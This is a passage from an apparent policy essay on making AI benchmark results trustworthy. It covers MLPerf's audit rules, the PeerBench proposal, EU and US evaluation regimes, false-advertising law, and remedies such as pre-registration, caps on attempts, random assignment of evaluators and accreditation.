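The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies test their own machines, submit the results with their code, and review one another's entries before the results become public. MLCommons also audits a few entries, including one picked at random in each round of the tests for running models. A company that announces a score without going through this process must label it unverified.

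Some of MLPerf's rules address faults that also occur in AI leaderboards. On the training tests, a company has to run the same task several times, discard the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. If five runs take 100, 101, 103, 104 and 110 minutes, the official time is the average of the middle three, about 102.7 minutes, and the company can't advertise the lucky 100-minute run. A company may enter a product that isn't on sale yet, but the result becomes invalid unless the company later makes the product available and confirms the result.

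Neither organisation records how many times a company tried before submitting. An MLPerf entrant can withdraw a result before publication, after seeing how its rivals did. Both organisations also depend on companies wanting to take part. Rivals who review each other's results are good at finding rule violations, but they are less likely to find faults that suit them all, such as a test that no longer resembles customers' work.

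AI developers could let competitors check their results for errors without giving away their models. They could share the instructions, the program around the model and a log of every answer. A score based on votes would be harder to review, because there is no correct answer to compare with each vote.

### A proctored exam for models

In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) draw on school and university entrance exams and ask why AI models should face weaker controls than students. They propose PeerBench, a platform that would issue certified scores alongside existing open benchmarks, and have built a prototype.

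Volunteer validators would write the questions and keep them secret until the test. All models would run in the same sealed computing environment, which would log every question and answer. Validators would review one another's questions and lose standing if they broke the rules. In each round they would retire some questions, publish them for research and write new ones. Any team could enter a model by paying for the computing it used. The model would get an overall score and separate scores for subjects such as mathematics and coding.

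PeerBench would have validators publish a hash of each test in advance to stop them from changing the answers later. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file would almost certainly change the code. Anyone could therefore check afterwards that the questions and answers were the original ones. The platform would then reveal a random sample of the questions for other validators to inspect.

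Community review might catch unfair selection of questions. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that can each solve half of a large pool of tasks. If a test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, they score 100% and 0%, even though they are equally good. Wohnig and colleagues object to a milder version of this in Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept questions that a particular set of models had got wrong.

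The hardest part of PeerBench would be the sealed environment. Developers of closed models may refuse to hand over the model files, and if such a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer will see every question in the first round. If validators replaced 20% of the questions each round, the developer could prepare for the other 80%. PeerBench could use each question only once, but it would then need far more good questions, which are expensive.

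Validators might also work for developers or know people who do. A reputation system discourages open cheating, but a validator could still favour a company by writing fair questions on the subjects its models handle best. None of the proposal's seven principles limits how many variants a team may enter. A developer could pay to test ten and advertise the best one unless the platform also published or counted the other nine.

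### What governments can require

Unlike a standards body, a law can require a developer to accept an evaluator. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce certain large-scale risks. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them one accepted way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for these risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of a serious search is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 working days.

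The developer still chooses the evaluator, and the second exception could become important if few organisations qualify. Signing is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break it up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An inflated ranking on a chatbot leaderboard would normally fall outside these rules because it isn't a large-scale risk to the public.

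Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test new models. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't need developers' fees, but they rely on developers to cooperate. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with both and that outside assessors had received early versions of o3. Not everyone thinks such testing works well, as the title of Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) shows.

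Government evaluators may favour their own country, even if they don't favour paying customers. When the American government's centre tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, it found that they trailed American models in performance and security, and the Commerce Secretary presented the result as proof of American dominance. The finding may have been accurate, but a Chinese buyer would still have the same reason to want a second opinion as someone reading OpenAI's tests of its own models.

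The British institute also offers a free testing program, Inspect, which lets different organisations run the same benchmark with the same settings. This removes one common cause of conflicting scores.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

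| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act would change the embedded arrangements most. A developer couldn't dismiss a government evaluator for writing a critical report, which would answer Gyges's objection about access. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and like the other two, it addresses dangerous models. None of the three seems likely to stop a developer from advertising the best of ten private scores.

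### False claims about performance

Consumer law already covers some misleading scores. In the United States, a company must have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before advertising it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that don't. In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, little better than guessing. Workado had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

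Customers and competitors can also sue. In 2019 Samsung agreed to settle a lawsuit by owners of its Galaxy S4 phone, who alleged that it had programmed the phone to run faster when it detected a benchmark app. A developer that gave a model special instructions only on Arena would be doing much the same thing.

Most practices that inflate AI scores are harder to challenge in court than fabrication, because the model usually did earn the score. Meta disclosed that its leaderboard entry was an experimental version of Maverick. American regulators consider the overall impression an advertisement makes, and small print doesn't always correct a misleading headline. But a person suing Meta would have to show harm from downloading a free model that ranked lower than expected. No regulator appears to have brought a case over a language model's leaderboard rank.

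Investors have separate protection against false statements. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had exaggerated their use of AI. A month later, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, the Supreme Court ruled that a company doesn't break the main anti-fraud rule merely by keeping quiet, but can break it by making a statement that is misleading because of what it leaves out.

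By that reasoning, a developer can safely hide nine poor results if it never mentions Arena, but is less clearly safe if it boasts of the tenth to investors. The omission would also have to matter to a reasonable investor, and the 9 points gained by luck in the earlier example of ten variants probably wouldn't.

### Which remedy fits which fault

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What it leaves alone |
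|---|---|---|
| Register of attempts | Readers can't tell a single result from the best of many | Practice runs outside the register |
| Cap on attempts | Rich developers can buy more chances | Selection by in-house tests |
| Random assignment | Developers choose a lenient evaluator | Developers that refuse any test |
| Pooled funding | Evaluators fear losing a customer | Evaluators that fear losing access |
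| Accreditation | Evaluators are careless or unqualified | Bias in what qualified evaluators test |
| Government testing | Developers refuse access | Political and national interests |

A register would record each test before it starts, with the model's name, the settings and the date, and would show a blank if no result followed. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance, and leaderboards could refuse unregistered results in the same way.

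There is some evidence that registration makes a difference. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, after registration became standard. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it probably explains some of it.

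A register also needs enforcement. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) found that researchers had reported results on time for only 41% of the trials covered by an American law. The law allowed heavy fines, but nobody had imposed any.

AI developers test their models constantly, so registering every run would be impractical and would overwhelm readers with data. A narrower rule could cover only scores that a developer wants to advertise. The developer would have to register the run beforehand and use test questions it hadn't seen. It could still practise as much as it liked, but a lucky practice score wouldn't carry over to the new questions. This rule combines a register with a held-out test set, and either would be much weaker alone.

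A cap on how many variants each developer may test does more for fairness between developers than a register of those variants, because it limits the advantage money can buy instead of only disclosing it. A cap also does more harm, since it can prevent a developer from finding its best variant. If scores come only from fresh votes or fresh questions, a cap is no longer needed to guard against lucky scores, and the remaining question is whether large developers should be allowed to test more variants than small ones.

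Assigning evaluators at random keeps developers from shopping for a favourable one. A developer can't pick the highest of several honest scores, and the evaluators' random errors cancel out on average.

Frontier AI has very few evaluators, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so assigning evaluators by a lottery like Gujarat's wouldn't change much today. It would also spread companies' secrets among more people. Anthropic withholds the design of its models from METR partly because METR's staff also work with its competitors. A platform could try random assignment soon for ordinary benchmarks, which reveal much less.

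Anthropic is an unusual supporter of pooled funding, and was due to publish a proposal on government support for embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. A pool would allow Accenture to criticise Anthropic without risking its fee. It wouldn't protect Accenture's other business with the company, and it wouldn't help METR, which takes no fee but needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building. If the pool were voluntary, a developer that contributed 40% of the money could threaten to leave, much as a large customer can. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would require a law and someone trustworthy to spend the money.

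Government testing can solve the problem of access, but it adds delay and usually secrecy. The delay may be worth accepting when a model could be dangerous, but it would often defeat the purpose of a product ranking. The top model on Arena can change within days, so a regulator that took 60 days to confirm each result would often certify models that no longer led. The TPC avoids this problem by letting companies publish after the audit, while competitors can still object.

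Accreditation would make evaluators prove their competence. In remarks summarised by EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argued that reviewers need expertise in the systems they assess and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. A weaker model can beat a stronger one if it has better software around it, so an evaluator that doesn't understand the software can easily rank the models incorrectly.

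Accreditation costs small evaluators more per evaluation. If it costs $200,000 a year, an organisation that carries out 100 evaluations a year pays $2,000 for each, while one that carries out two pays $100,000. Developers might also lobby to write the qualifications evaluators must meet, and the result could be a few large evaluators that depend on developers for business.

A strict independence rule could shut out people who find faults. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uncovered the private variants and prompted Arena to change its rules. Most of the paper's researchers worked for a competitor of the companies they investigated, so they would have failed almost any test of independence. A regulator could avoid this by using accreditation only to decide whose results count as official, while leaving anyone free to run tests and publish what they find.
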